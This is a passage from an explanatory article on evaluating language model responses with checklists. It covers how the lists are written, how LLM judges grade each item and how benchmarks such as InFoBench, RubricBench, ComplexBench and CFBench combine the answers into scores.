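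The group's ratings suggest that far fewer items are baseless. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 732 model-written items and 574 human-written ones on how necessary they were to the request. It gave the lowest score, meaning irrelevant or invented, to 17.9% of the model's items and 10.1% of the human ones. The average scores were close, at 3.68 and 3.83 out of 5. Missing items therefore look like a bigger problem than invented ones, which fits the two worked cases.

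### How far the result carries

The size of the gap depends heavily on how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They kept a pair if it met any of three conditions: the request was complex, the worse response looked better on the surface, or judges made several reasoning errors when evaluating it. A response counted as looking better if it was at least one and a half times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. These choices explain how two judges without a list could score around 40%, well below guessing. Selecting pairs on which judges go wrong also lowers the scores of models working unaided, but the pairs weren't selected for errors judges made with the human lists, so the 27-point gap may not hold for ordinary requests.

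Ordinary pairs can be much easier, as Zhou and Tan's results on RewardBench show. Excluding ties, their direct lists favored the better response in 75 of 85 pairs. The lists may not have been needed, though. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% across RewardBench and two similar benchmarks with no list, and 78.5% with a list it wrote itself.

Models' lists also fall short of experts' lists on requests that were not chosen for misleading pairs. *GenRubric* (2026) uses 700 requests in health care, finance, law and research, although 300 of them come from subsets labeled hard. The ranking of responses based on Qwen3.5-397B's lists had a correlation of only 0.29 with the ranking based on experts' lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

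*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) compared model-written and expert-written lists on HealthBench by changing responses to raise or lower their scores on one list and measuring the effect on the other. Changes that lowered the score on one list usually lowered it on the other, but improvements carried over very little. A model's list may therefore be good enough to catch a response that has become worse, but still be a poor guide to improving a good one.

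### Better generated lists

The methods in RubricBench mostly prompt a model and accept what it writes. Tkachenko and colleagues' method, Rubricon, puts more work into each list. It starts with example responses from a strong model and a weak one. GPT-5.1 drafts five lists, and a judge grades the examples on every item. For each item, Rubricon calculates an edge:

edge = pass rate of the strong model's responses − pass rate of the weak model's responses

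It keeps the draft with the highest average edge, then adds items in four ways. It recovers useful items from the discarded drafts and checks that the list covers every requirement in the request. It also generates deliberately bad responses whose faults the list might miss, and turns any faults that a separate reviewer finds into new items. Finally, it generates a response meant to pass every item and looks for what is still missing. It then removes items with an edge below −0.10 and any that an evasive or weak response could pass.

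Tkachenko and colleagues tested Rubricon's lists on responses from eight other models, some newer than the model that wrote the lists. Across four benchmarks with expert lists, the average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.359 for a first draft, 0.408 after one round of adding and pruning, and 0.428 after two. The best competing method scored 0.393. The largest gain in the first round, from 0.362 to 0.388, came from the deliberately bad responses. A small model trained on Rubricon's lists also scored 4.5% higher on physicians' HealthBench criteria than one trained on the competing method's lists.

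A correlation of 0.43 still leaves a lot of disagreement, though it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the model without knowing how closely two experts' lists would agree. Rubricon also had expert help on two of the four benchmarks, where it received an expert's response or step-by-step reasoning along with the request.

On RubricBench, Rubricon chose correctly only 59.8% of the time, even though Tkachenko and colleagues counted only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10. The next best method scored 59.3%. One reason may be that an item shows an edge only when the strong model behaves better than the weak one. If both try to write a converter for every SQL query, no item about admitting the limits would show an edge. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished lists.

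Sun and colleagues got much closer to the human result by learning from people's choices. They took about 36,600 requests from a dataset called HelpSteer3, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had a model propose criteria that distinguished the two. This produced a bank of about a thousand criteria, each with a learned weight. For each new request, a small trained network picks up to six of them. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the bank scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for human-written lists and 59.0% for lists the judge wrote itself.

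Most of that gain depends on the weights. When Sun and colleagues gave the selected criteria equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%. The bank therefore works more like a statistical model of what people prefer, with written criteria as its inputs, than like a checklist. It may also have had an advantage because some of RubricBench's pairs come from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the test pairs, but the bank could still reflect the preferences of the same group of annotators.

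The bank and the human lists also led to the right choice about equally often, but not always on the same pairs. On 152 pairs only the bank led to the right choice, and on 155 only the human list did. In one of those 155, the task was to polish a personal statement for graduate school. Using the bank, the judge preferred a bulleted list of suggestions to the revised statement, because no selected criterion covered whether the response had done the task, which is probably the first item a person would write.

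### Lists written by one model and used by another

Evaluators often have one model write the lists and another grade with them. The evidence so far suggests that a judge can use lists that aren't in its own style. Sun and colleagues built their bank with GPT-OSS-120B and gave it unchanged to four other judges, which scored between 77.4% and 82.4% on RubricBench. The same four scored between 51.8% and 64.4% with lists they had written themselves. The bank is an unusual kind of list, so this result may not hold for ordinary ones.

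*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses a more typical setup, in which four models write the lists and GPT-4.1-mini always does the final grading. A method that tests and improves the lists beat simple prompting for every writer, with relative gains of 2.7% to 16.7%. The choice of writer mattered more than the method. On JudgeBench, a collection of answer pairs with one right and one wrong answer, accuracy with the improved lists ranged from 64.0% to 86.2%. Lists by GPT-4.1, the writer most closely related to the judge, gave the lowest accuracy. Belonging to the judge's model family was therefore no great advantage, although on questions with a right answer, a strong writer may be able to put that answer into the list.

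### Requirements that appear during grading

All of these comparisons use the finished human list as the standard, but people change their minds about what belongs on it. Shankar and colleagues saw this when they watched the nine practitioners use EvalGen. The participants graded outputs from a task that involved extracting up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describing each entity in a sentence. As they graded more outputs, they added criteria and reinterpreted existing ones, and some went back to change earlier grades. Although people need criteria to grade outputs, they develop those criteria partly through grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift.

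Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria. One of them said he or she couldn't have extracted all the rules from the prompt, and had found "some rules that aren't included in the prompt" while grading. A participant who had started with the criteria regretted it and said, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first".

The study was small, and most participants worked on a prompt that someone else had written. They had to discover what the task required, so they may have changed their criteria more than the prompt's author would have. But people can also overlook requirements in their own requests.

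This makes it harder to decide what a checklist author should see. RubricBench's annotators saw only the request, so they couldn't favor a particular response, but they also couldn't learn anything from grading responses. They may have left out requirements they would have endorsed after reading a few. A generated item that matches nothing in the human list might be one of those requirements.

A sensible compromise is to draft the list from the request, grade a sample of responses from several models, and revise the list. The list is then finalized before a different set of responses is graded. The person revising it should not know which model wrote which response. If the list changes later, the evaluator has to regrade the old responses, since scores from two versions aren't comparable. Some later changes are likely, because newer models will make mistakes that nobody saw in the original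 sample.

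## Grading each requirement

Once the checklist is final, a grader answers every item for every response. If the grader is a language model, the evaluator has to decide what to show it, how strictly it should apply each item and which answers to allow, and any of these choices can change an answer from yes to no.

### One grading call

For InFoBench, Qin and colleagues sent GPT-4 the grading rules, any input text that came with the request, the response and one item. GPT-4 answered YES or NO. The next item followed in the same conversation, so GPT-4 could see its earlier answers. They also tried sending all the items at once and sending each in a fresh conversation. They found the first method more effective but give no figures.

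They left the request out of the prompt because they expected the items to cover everything in it. One of their examples shows the risk. A user asked for an eviction notice for a tenant named John Smith, and the model repeated the request, changing "Generate" to "Generated". When the item asked whether the notice included the tenant's name, GPT-4 answered yes, even though the response contained only the name and no actual notice. A judge that could compare the response with the request might have detected the copying.

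*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) does give the judge the request. It is a benchmark for coding agents, which are models that explore and change a codebase on their own. Checklists supply some or all of each grade. For tasks that involve reorganizing code, the judge reads the task, the agent's changes and one checklist item, then returns a verdict and a justification. The judge is told to check only whether the response does what the item describes, not whether doing it is a good idea. An item with several parts passes only if all of them hold, but if an item gives examples after "such as", one of them is enough.

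As in CoPrompter, an item can describe a prohibited action, so that YES is the bad answer. If the judge answers YES to "Modifies existing test files", a program later converts that answer into a fail, so the judge never has to work out that doing something counts as failing. Han and Kim (2026) observed the error this avoids in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They had judges grade a response made up entirely of questions against a medical criterion that is met only if the response does not ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, but recorded that it met the criterion. GPT-6 Luna returned the same wrong verdict without an explanation.

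### Strict answers, missing answers and partial credit

InFoBench's strict rule, that any deviation means "no", works best when the item has a clear boundary. But Qin and colleagues mention an item on whether a letter is "around 250 words", and graders can't tell from the rule whether 220 words counts as a deviation.

Their prompt also requires a "no" when the response lacks the information needed to answer. Suppose a model writes ten correct hotel reviews and no summary. The response fails the items on whether there is a summary, how long it is and what it contains, so it meets five of eight requirements, or 62.5%.

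*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, lets the judge answer "cannot assess" instead. The evaluator can then skip the item, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a fail. If the evaluator skips the two items about the missing summary, the score rises to five out of six, or 83%. A model that wrote a three-sentence summary but missed the main points would get only 75%, so skipping items can reward a model for leaving out the hard part.

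Skipping an item is better when its condition never arises, such as a requirement to define abbreviations when the response has none. InFoBench's rule could fail that response for lack of information. A single rule for the whole checklist will therefore get some items wrong, so the person writing the list should mark which items can be skipped.

A grader may also lack the knowledge to answer, for example when an item asks whether three adjectives come from Latin. Qin and colleagues gave their crowd workers an "unknown" option for such cases and left those answers out of the results.

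Partial credit addresses a different weakness of the strict rule, which grades a response with one overlong hotel review the same as a response with ten. Autorubric allows an item to have several ordered options, each with a value between 0 and 1. The item on review length could give 1 if all ten reviews have one sentence, 0.5 if eight or nine do, and 0 otherwise. Graders then have to agree on how well the response met the requirement as well as whether it did.

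Graded scores seem to be harder for a model to assign than yes/no answers. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot conversations with reference labels. It matched the reference label 87% of the time for factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion. For four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the exact label only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. The graded options may not have caused this difference, since factual accuracy may be easier to judge than naturalness. Another limitation is that a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels.

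*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, gives no partial credit on any item. Experts had to write each item so that a response either satisfies it or doesn't, and assign it points according to its importance. Anything that can be met to different degrees then has to be split into several items, which makes the list longer but gives the judge simpler questions.

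### InFoBench's comparison of graders

In 2024, Qin and colleagues compared three sources of grades on 50 requests, each with responses from five models. Three experts in language processing graded every item, researching online when needed, and their majority answer counted as correct. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers also graded each item and were scored by their majority answer, while GPT-4 graded alone. Accuracy is the share of items on which a source matched the experts' majority.

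| Grader | Cost | Time | 25 easy requests | 25 hard requests | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $1,416.00 | 24 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crowd workers | $187.50 | 36 hours | 90% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 1 hour | 93% | 87% | 89% |

The experts' accuracy is 100% by definition. GPT-4 was more accurate than the crowd workers, especially on the hard requests, and cost about a tenth as much. This was a good argument for using a model as the judge at the time, but both GPT-4 and its price are now long out of date.

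The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. GPT-4 graded six models on the full dataset, and they passed 78% to 89% of the items. If the experts passed a similar share in this comparison, a grader who said yes to everything would have been about as accurate as the crowd workers. A kappa for each grader would have shown how far its agreement with the experts exceeded chance, but the comparison reports only accuracy. Errors on single items also add up when the evaluator compares whole responses. GPT-4's grades led to the same result as the experts' (one response better, or a tie) for only 59% of pairs, though they reversed the order for just 3%. The crowd workers' grades matched the experts' result for 52% of pairs and reversed the order for 14%.

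Qin and colleagues examined GPT-4's mistakes after setting aside the 30% to 40% of items on which the experts often disagreed. Several mistakes involved counting. GPT-4 accepted a 17-character string as having exactly 20 characters because the response introduced it as "a 20 character random alphanumeric string". Other mistakes involved layout, such as misjudging a supposed six-by-six grid that had only three columns.

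One of the listed errors may not be GPT-4's fault. A user asked for five first-date ideas with an estimated cost for each, and the checklist question was whether the ideas were unique and suited different budgets. The response described some ideas as cheap and others as more expensive but gave no amounts. The experts answered no because the costs were missing. GPT-4 answered yes, but it wasn't shown the request for costs, and the question didn't mention them.

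Switching to a later version of GPT-4 as judge lowered every model's score on the full dataset by 3.9 to 6.0 percentage points but did not change the ranking. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even when the responses and items are identical.

### A harder test of judges

A test made up of ordinary items mostly shows that judges can recognize an obvious pass. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) concentrates on items that judges dispute. It uses 20,685 items, written or checked by people, from six existing benchmarks, including InFoBench and AdvancedIF. Nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters wrote the responses, so the failures are real model errors, not ones planted by the researchers.

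The group then narrowed the collection in three stages:

1. Four judges (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an experimental DeepSeek-V3.2) graded each whole checklist in one pass. The researchers discarded every item on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judges graded each remaining item separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the item went into the easy set with their shared answer as its label.
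3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' reasons for each item still in dispute and gave their own verdicts. If the two agreed, the item went into the hard set. If they didn't, the researchers discarded it.

This produced 3,486 judgments, 2,034 easy and 1,452 hard. Even the easy items caused disagreement in the first pass, so neither set represents the items on a typical checklist.

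Pan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the items that should pass and the items that should fail:

balanced accuracy = (share of true yes items graded yes + share of true no items graded no) / 2

Suppose 90 of 100 items should pass. A judge that passes every item has an ordinary accuracy of 90%, but its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing. A judge that correctly grades 81 of the 90 passes and 5 of the 10 failures has a lower ordinary accuracy, 86%, but a much higher balanced accuracy, 70%.

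| Judge | Easy set | Hard set | Part in setting the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.18% | – | None |
| GPT-4o | 84.41% | 55.97% | None |
| o3-mini | 87.17% | 70.24% | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.55% | 75.89% | None |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.87% | 63.85% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.65% | Voted in stages 1 and 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.08% | Voted in stages 1 and 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.28% | None |
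| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.55% | Decided hard labels |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 79.93% | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.04% | None |
| o3 | – | 84.81% | Decided hard labels |

GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, scored only six points above guessing on the hard set. It scored 84.41% on the easy set, and most items on a typical checklist are probably even easier, so it likely grades them much better than chance.

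The way the hard set was built affects the scores in the table's last column. An item could reach the hard set only if the four voting judges split on it twice, so at least one of them was wrong each time. This selection lowers the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1. It doesn't lower o3's score in the same way, because every hard label is a verdict that o3 gave after reading the other judges' reasons. Its 84.81% is how often it reached the same verdict without those reasons, so it isn't independent evidence that o3 is the best judge. Gemini 3 Pro had no part in the labels and scored nearly as high, which is better evidence that a strong judge can handle disputed items.

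The labels contain errors. When two people graded a random sample of 160 items from both sets, their agreed answers matched the labels 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. A judge that always agreed with them would therefore score only about 85%. The test can separate weak judges from strong ones, but it can't show whether o3 or Gemini 3 Pro still grades less accurately than a careful person.

### One item at a time, with reasons first

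Pan and colleagues also varied whether the judge received the whole checklist in one call or one item per call, and whether it gave only verdicts or wrote out its reasons first. The table shows balanced accuracy for two judges on a sample of items from both sets, and on the hard items separately.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-32B, all | GPT-4.1, all | Qwen2.5-32B, hard | GPT-4.1, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
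| Whole list, verdicts only | 60.95% | 63.40% | 48.96% | 50.50% |
| Whole list, reasons first | 69.90% | 70.44% | 57.61% | 59.03% |
| One item, verdict only | 68.95% | 75.47% | 51.01% | 55.99% |
| One item, reasons first | 77.38% | 82.17% | 62.80% | 63.23% |

Both changes helped both judges, and together they raised GPT-4.1's score by almost 19 points. But the labels on the easy items favor the last row, because they are the verdicts that four judges, including GPT-4.1, reached when they graded one item at a time and gave reasons. GPT-4.1 scored 95.72% on the easy items in that set-up, largely because it was compared against verdicts it had helped produce.

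The hard items are a fairer test, although o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had read reasons that came from single-item grading. Grading these items singly added only four to five points when the judges gave reasons first. But on hard items from conversations with a system prompt, both judges did better with the whole list. GPT-4.1 scored 67.35% with the list and 63.18% without it. Seeing the items together may help because items in a system prompt depend on one another, but the experiment doesn't test this.

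A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a judge's reasons can influence its verdict only if it writes them first. After the verdict, it can only defend what it has already decided. The SWE Atlas prompt has the judge give its verdict first and its justification second. The justification still helps anyone checking the grades, but reasoning can improve the verdict only if the judge also reasons before it starts to answer.

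Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Han and Kim used HealthBench's medical conversations to compare the official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation, with a prompt that asked only for a score. They measured agreement with physicians using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the two verdicts. The official prompt reached 0.619 and the score-only prompt 0.681. The prompts differed in other ways too, so asking for an explanation may not have caused the lower agreement.

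Showing the judge graded examples has an equally uncertain effect. Qin and colleagues saw no significant improvement. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five examples when it graded answers to college chemistry questions, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 wrong verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. In their chatbot test, removing the examples lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano by 2.7 points and raised that of Llama 3.1 8B by 2.1. They ran each set-up only once, so changes this small may be due to chance.

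Grading items one at a time is expensive. LexRubric has 12,337 items, so testing 18 models on it requires about 222,000 verdicts. An evaluator can save money by having the judge grade a whole list at once, but the scores will depend more on which judge is used. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 grade the same responses from one small model. The judges' scores ranged from 55% to 80% when they graded whole lists without giving reasons, and from 62% to 74% when they graded items one at a time and gave reasons.

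### Items that judges get wrong

Pan and colleagues sorted their items into 13 types and compared four judges on each. They name five types as common weak points: staying on topic, format, general quality, completing the task and keeping up a persona. Three of the four judges did worse on persona items than they did on average. For one of these items, the judge must decide whether the model responded like "a painfully shy 11 year old girl", which two careful readers could disagree about.

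The evidence on format is weaker. Format items were compared with counting and ordering items, on which some judges do very well. o3-mini was right on 84.9% of format items, below its 88.6% on counting items but above its overall accuracy of 81.4%.

Accuracy depends more on the judge than on the type of item. gpt-oss-120b was right on 81.6% of persona items, its worst type, while GPT-4o was right on 79.0% of style and tone items, its best. The gap was largest on items about order, such as whether a list runs from the oldest book to the newest, where GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 94.7%. GPT-4o was also right on only 68.7% of counting items, so it still had the weakness that Qin and colleagues saw in an earlier GPT-4. A program can often check counts and fixed orders instead, which avoids the problem.

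### Repeating, agreeing and being right

A "reliable" judge could be one that gives the same verdict every time, agrees with other judges, or agrees with people. Researchers measure these separately, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

Repeatability is the easiest property to achieve. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 responses five times, and it gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of 510 items. For their legal benchmark, Chen and colleagues set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. This makes verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate, since a consistent judge may miscount a 17-character string every time or answer yes to every item.

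Agreement between judges varies much more. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade research reports from three AI systems against 931 expert-written items. The two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of items requiring critical analysis, about twice the rate for items about listing things or about depth. Both ranked the three systems in the same order, but Sonnet gave OpenAI's system a score of 0.620 and Gemini gave it 0.771.

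On the coding tasks in SWE Atlas, three stronger judges agreed more closely, with kappas between 0.739 and 0.837. Raghavendra and colleagues credit this agreement to their atomic, self-contained items. They had also removed any item that at least two of three experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. But the subject and the judges also differ from those in the research-report test, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the items contributed.

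If the score is meant to reflect human judgment, the judge needs to agree with people. Raghavendra and colleagues compared judges with human graders on 200 gradings from the coding tasks. Kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5, which they chose as their judge. All three figures are high, but 200 gradings are too few to establish that Opus is better than GPT-5. If only a tenth of the items in such a sample should fail, just 20 of them test whether a judge catches failures.

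The chemistry answers show that judges don't always do this well. Even with five examples, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human grades only 80.7% of the time. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reached 86.8% in earlier research after training on human-graded answers to the same questions. It presumably learned how those graders applied the criteria, which the written criteria don't fully describe.

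### When clearer wording doesn't help

If judges disagree about an item, its wording may be unclear, and rewriting it might help. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They split existing grading guidelines into clauses and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human grades. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

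The clearest result came from a collection of news summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as coherence. Han and Kim measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle five judges and ordered scales. Alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the other clauses barely changed it, so the choice of clauses mattered.

The correlation between the judges' ranking of the summaries and the experts' was 0.501 before the rewriting and 0.494 after it. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, which is consistent with a small improvement or a slightly larger decline. The control had the highest correlation, 0.516, but its lead over the targeted rewriting could be due to chance.

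In the hotel questionnaire, for example, the editor has no way of knowing what the hotel meant by "helpful." If the editor replaces the word with a list of topics to cover, the judges will agree, but they will agree on the wrong answer if the hotel wanted open questions.

On the medical conversations and on a set of chatbot dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. It changed only five of the 34 medical criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the cases. The judges gave one score for each quality of a summary or dialogue, not one for each clause, so the result may not fully apply to checklists with a verdict per item. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find the unclear clauses, then using the original instructions or a small set of human grades to decide what those clauses should mean.

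## Combining the answers into a score

After grading, the evaluator has a yes or no for every item and usually wants a single number for each model. The evaluator can combine the answers using several different rules, and two rules applied to the same answers can rank two models in opposite orders.

### Three basic rules

Suppose a test set has N requests, and a model's response to request i gets a yes on y_i of its m_i items. The three most common scores are:

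DRFR = (sum of all y_i) / (sum of all m_i)

per-request mean = (sum of all y_i / m_i) / N

all-must-pass score = (number of requests where y_i = m_i) / N

Qin and colleagues' DRFR pools the items of the whole test set, so a request with more items counts for more, whereas the per-request mean gives every request the same weight. The names of the scores vary between papers. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 Chinese requests, calls the per-request mean the Constraint Satisfaction Rate and the all-must-pass score the Instruction Satisfaction Rate.

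Suppose a test has two requests, the first with two items and the second with eight. Model A meets both items of the first request and five of the second. Model B meets one item of the first and seven of the second.

| Model | Short request | Long request | DRFR | Per-request mean | All-must-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 of 2 | 7 of 8 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 |

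B scores higher on DRFR because eight of the ten items come from the long request, and B did better on it. A scores higher on the per-request mean, where a failed item lowers the score by 25 points on the short request and about 6 on the long one. A also scores higher under all-must-pass because it fully satisfied one user, while B fully satisfied neither.

The difference also matters on real test sets. Half of InFoBench's 500 requests are hard, and they contain 1,560 of the 2,250 items, or 69%. A model that met 95% of the items on every easy request and 80% on every hard one would score about 85% under DRFR and 88% under the per-request mean. DRFR also depends on how finely each request is split. Splitting the hotel-review request into 21 items instead of 8 would more than double its weight in the total.

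Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, use two of these rules under other names. They start with a simple request and add one constraint at a time, up to five, so that "recommend 5 films" becomes five Chinese films, then five Chinese films released before 1990. At each level they report:

hard satisfaction rate = share of responses that satisfy every constraint

soft satisfaction rate = share of all constraints satisfied

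The hard rate is the all-must-pass score. The soft rate equals both DRFR and the per-request mean, because all requests at one level have the same number of constraints. For a 2023 version of GPT-4, both rates were 84.7% at level 1, where each request has only one constraint. At level 5, the soft rate was 72.3% and the hard rate was 61.9%.

Jiang and colleagues add a third score, the number of consecutive levels a model passes in full, starting from level 1 and averaged over the initial requests. GPT-4 averaged 3.3. Levels after the first failure don't count, so a model that passes levels 1, 3, 4 and 5 but fails level 2 gets a 1. Such recoveries are common. After GPT-4 failed at one level, it also failed at the higher levels only 42.2% of the time.

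### Items that depend on one another

All three rules treat the items as independent, but many are not. A hotel-review response with no summary fails three of the eight items for one omission and gets 62.5%, while a response in which all ten reviews are too long fails only one and gets 87.5%. The missing summary lowers the score more only because the list has three items on it, though the user may well care more about the reviews.

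Skipping items about a missing summary can reward a model for leaving it out. It is better to give the three summary items a third of a point each, so the whole summary counts as much as one other item. A missing summary then gives 5 out of 6 points, or 83%. A summary that is too long and misses the main points gives 89%, and one that is only too long gives 94%. Responses with better summaries therefore score higher, and a missing summary isn't counted as three full failures.

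Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, go the other way and build the dependence into the score. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 requests and 5,306 yes/no items. It distinguishes four ways in which a request can combine its constraints:

- Single: there is only one constraint.
- And: the response must satisfy several constraints at once, such as a summary in bullet points and under 100 words.
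- Chain: the response must complete several tasks in order, such as giving the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then its background, then its influence.
- Selection: the response must follow the branch that fits a condition, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and otherwise in Chinese.

A request can also nest one type inside another. The final answer to an item is yes only if the judge answered yes to that item and to every item it depends on:

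final answer to q = (answer to q) × (product of the answers to all items that q depends on)

Yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so a single failed prerequisite makes the product 0. The evaluator then computes DRFR from the final answers. Suppose each branch of the painting request also sets a word limit. A description of the *Mona Lisa* in English fails the selection, so it also fails the item on length, even if it keeps to the limit. This seems right, because the model wrote something the user didn't want. The rule is less convincing for chains, where every item of a later task depends on the earlier task. If the model gave the wrong year for the *Mona Lisa*, a correct account of the painting's influence would also score 0.

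GPT-4 scored 0.881 on And requests, 0.766 on chains, 0.765 on selections and 0.675 on requests that combine chains with selections. Wen and colleagues conclude that complex structures are harder for models. But some of the drop must come from the scoring rule, because one early mistake in a chain or a selection causes other items to be marked as failed, which doesn't happen in an And request.

People also compared 500 pairs of responses, choosing the better one or a tie, as a check on the dependency rule. Scores with the rule agreed with their choices on 61.4% of pairs, and scores without it on 57.4%. This difference of 20 pairs supports the rule only weakly.

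For selections, Wen and colleagues extend the all-must-pass rule to groups of requests. Their annotators had made the first branch correct in about 70% of two-branch requests, so a model could do well by always choosing it. They therefore wrote versions of each request in which the other branches were correct. A model gets credit only if it meets every item in every version. On nested selections, GPT-4 did this for 14.9% of the groups.

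### Weights and priorities

Even independent items rarely matter equally. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user asking for the capital of France. A response that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than one that correctly names Paris, because the minor items together count for more than the essential one.

Weights can prevent this. If w_k is the weight of item k and the weights add up to 1, then:

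weighted score = sum of the w_k of all items answered yes

Suppose the checklist has one item each for the right city, the heading and the closing. With equal weights, a response with only the right city scores 0.33, and a response with the wrong city but both the heading and the closing scores 0.67. If the city counts three times as much as each of the other items, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first response scores 0.6 and the second scores 0.4. If the city counted only twice as much, both would score 0.5.

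A model can choose the weights, but it does this poorly when it assigns them all at once. Yang and colleagues instead have GPT-4.1 compare two items at a time and choose which matters more for the request. GPT-4.1 gets each pair in both orders, and its choice counts only if it is the same both times. The more important item should then have a fixed multiple of the other's weight, and a standard linear algebra calculation finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, GPT-4.1 repeats them with its earlier reasons as input.

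On six sets of response pairs with known preferences, these weights beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. On RubricBench, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.5%. Weights that GPT-4.1 assigned directly did slightly worse than equal weights on two of the six sets. The group chose the fixed multiple and one other setting separately for each set, so the gains may be smaller on new data. They are also far smaller than the gain of more than 20 points that RubricBench's judges got from human-written lists. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the length of the list, from 56 for 8 items to 380 for 20.

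*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) defines "failure score retention" as the largest share of the score a response can keep after failing one item that an expert panel considers essential. With eight equally weighted items, it is 87.5%, and with twenty, it is 95%. An evaluator who would reject a response for that one failure should not weight the items equally.

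CFBench avoids the problem by dividing the items into primary and secondary ones. If A is the share of secondary items that a response meets, then:

priority score = 1 if the response meets every primary item and 0.5 + 0.5 × A is greater than 0.8; otherwise 0

The average over all requests is the Priority Satisfaction Rate. In one example, a user wants an introduction to two language models, with numbered points, in at most 100 words and 10 sentences. The content is the primary item, and the other three are secondary. A response that breaks only the numbering rule gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83 and passes. A response that meets all three secondary items but misses the content fails, even though both responses meet three of the four items.

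Zhang and colleagues based the threshold of 0.8 on user feedback. In effect, it requires a response to meet more than 60% of the secondary items. With one or two secondary items, a response has to meet them all, while with three or four it can miss one. CFBench has an average of 2.4 secondary items per request, so the rule often allows no failures. It still produces higher scores than all-must-pass. On the hard half of the benchmark, GPT-4o satisfied 81.6% of constraints on average and passed 58.2% of requests under the priority rule, compared with 43.8% under all-must-pass.

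### Negative points

Some items describe things a response should not do, such as inventing a source. The evaluator can give these items negative points, so that a yes lowers the score. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, follows the scoring method of HealthBench, the medical benchmark with physician-written criteria. Each item has a positive or negative weight, a judge marks it as present or absent, and the model's score is the mean over requests. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, spells out a formula of this kind:

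score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose a list has items worth 10 and 5 points and a penalty of 10 for an invented source. A response that meets both items but invents a source gets 100 × (15 − 10) / 15 = 33%. The denominator leaves out the penalties because, as *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains, the best a response can do on a negative item is to avoid it, which adds nothing. If the denominator were 15 − 10 = 5, a perfect response would score 300%.

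A response that meets only the 5-point item and invents a source scores −33%. *Beyond Fluency* keeps negative scores, on the grounds that a wrong answer with fabrications is misleading as well as unhelpful. Other benchmarks set a floor at zero. If a model scores 100% on one request and −33% on the next, its mean is 33% without the floor and 50% with it. With a floor, further errors also don't lower the score of a response that has already reached zero.

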